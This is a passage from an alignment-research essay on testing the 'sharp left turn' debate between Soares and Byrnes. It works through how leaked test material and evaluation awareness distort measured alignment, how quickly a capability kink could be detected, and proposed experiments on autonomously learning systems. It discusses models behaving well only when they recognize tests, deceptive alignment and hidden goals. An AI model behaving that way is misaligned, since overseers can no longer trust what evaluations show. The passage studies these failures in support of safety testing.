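Leakage would spoil this test by making held-out domains familiar. Test material can reach a model through published examples, records of earlier tests, or training data written by an older model that took the tests. In an earlier example, *C* was 0.75, *A* was 0.50 and *G* was 0.25. Suppose a fifth of the held-out tasks leak, and the model does as well on those as on trained tasks. *C* then rises to 0.80 and *A* to 0.60, so *G* falls to 0.20. In general, if a fraction *ℓ* of the tasks leaks in this way, the measured gap is (1 − *ℓ*) times the real one. If more of the material leaked with each generation of models, the measured gap could shrink even if the real one stayed the same.

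Evaluation awareness would distort the results more because it mainly affects conduct. A model that recognizes a test has reason to behave well, but it will usually try to do the task either way. In the same example, the model behaves as intended in 90% of trained tasks and 45% of held-out ones. If it recognizes 60% of the tasks in each group as tests and behaves perfectly in those, the measured rates become 96% and 78%. *A* rises from 0.50 to 0.81, and *G* falls from 0.25 to −0.06. Researchers would conclude that alignment generalizes slightly better than capability, even though capability actually generalizes better.

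Keeping a test out of the training data can conflict with keeping the model from recognizing it as a test. An invented domain, such as a fictional chemistry with its own laws, can't have appeared in the training data, but a model can easily tell that it is artificial. A realistic domain is more convincing but more likely to have appeared there. Researchers could use both and compare the results. If the model behaved much better in the invented domains, they should suspect that it had recognized those tests. Similar results in both would be more reassuring, though a capable model might recognize both kinds.

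Some researchers argue that monitoring, though imperfect, can limit the difference between measured and actual alignment. They may be right about today's models, but that limit would also have to hold for later models, which may be better at recognizing tests.

### How soon would a kink be visible?

Suppose a capability index rises by 15 points a year, and its slope then doubles to 30. The excess over the old trend grows by 15 points a year. If forecasts from the old trend have a typical error of 2 points, an observer might wait for a departure of twice that, or 4 points, before calling it a kink. This takes

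4 / 15 = 0.27 years, or about 3.2 months.

A smaller kink takes longer to detect. If the slope rises by only 30%, the excess grows by 4.5 points a year, and the observer needs almost eleven months.

Both estimates are optimistic because they treat the old slope as known exactly. Suppose it is uncertain by 2 points a year, and the forecast reaches two years beyond the middle of the data. That adds an error of 4 points, which combines with the original 2-point error to give √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 points. Even if the slope doubles, scores would take about seven months to differ from the forecast by twice that amount.

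The gaps between releases also delay detection. If leading models appear every three months, an excess that passes 4 points just after one release can't be seen until the next. The observer could wait for a second model to confirm the change, but that would take even longer, and acting without confirmation would lead to false alarms. If errors follow a bell curve, a single release has about a 2% chance of being 4 points above the forecast by luck, and the chance that this happens at least once in four releases is about 9%.

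All this would detect only a kink in capability. The observer would need a similar test for alignment.

A sudden jump would give less warning than a continuous change, because no model would be released partway through it. Developers could test a model repeatedly during training, which might reveal that an apparent jump between finished models is actually a steep climb. They would then have to be willing to stop training partway through, and the model would have to be safe enough to test at that stage.

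### The first system that learns openly by itself

The most informative system to test would be the first one capable of open-ended autonomous learning, because Soares and his critics make different predictions about its alignment.

Some systems already learn by themselves in narrow fields. AlphaProof, for example, searches for mathematical proofs. Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* is about an ability to learn this way in any field. A system that only proves theorems has few chances to lie or resist shutdown, so we can learn little about alignment from its record.

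One round of testing before release wouldn't be enough. Byrnes supports such tests but doesn't think they can provide high confidence, because the AI will later have ideas that nobody can predict. He compares this to his own uncertainty about what humanity will become, despite all he has seen of human behavior and knows about his own mind. He thinks the relevant comparison is with how a person's values change over decades, rather than while they answer one question.

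Researchers could follow three copies of a contained system for several months. They might let one copy learn without correction, correct the second regularly, and prevent the third from keeping anything it learned. Every week, they would give all three the same kinds of conduct tests in held-out domains. If only the uncorrected copy got worse, this would support Byrnes's view that autonomy causes the problem and suggest that supervision works. If the corrected copy got worse too, Soares's position would look much stronger. If both learners mastered fields far from their training and stayed aligned, his prediction would have failed in the kind of system it is about, provided the learners weren't hiding their goals.

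Observing a sharp left turn would be most useful if it first happened in a weak system. *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens* argues that a first turn near human-level capabilities would be dangerous, because researchers could not have studied deceptive alignment in experiments beforehand and would not have powerful AI tools to help them. It suggests putting weak models into environments that encourage alignment to fail, so researchers can study small sharp left turns deliberately. A commenter thinks even human-level AI would probably be easy to contain in a well-built simulation, but the person who replied was skeptical.

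A weak learner is safer to study but less like the system that Soares describes. If it stayed aligned, he could reasonably say that its capabilities hadn't generalized far enough to count. To avoid that dispute, both sides would have to agree beforehand on which fields the system must master, and how well, starting from what it knew when its training ended.
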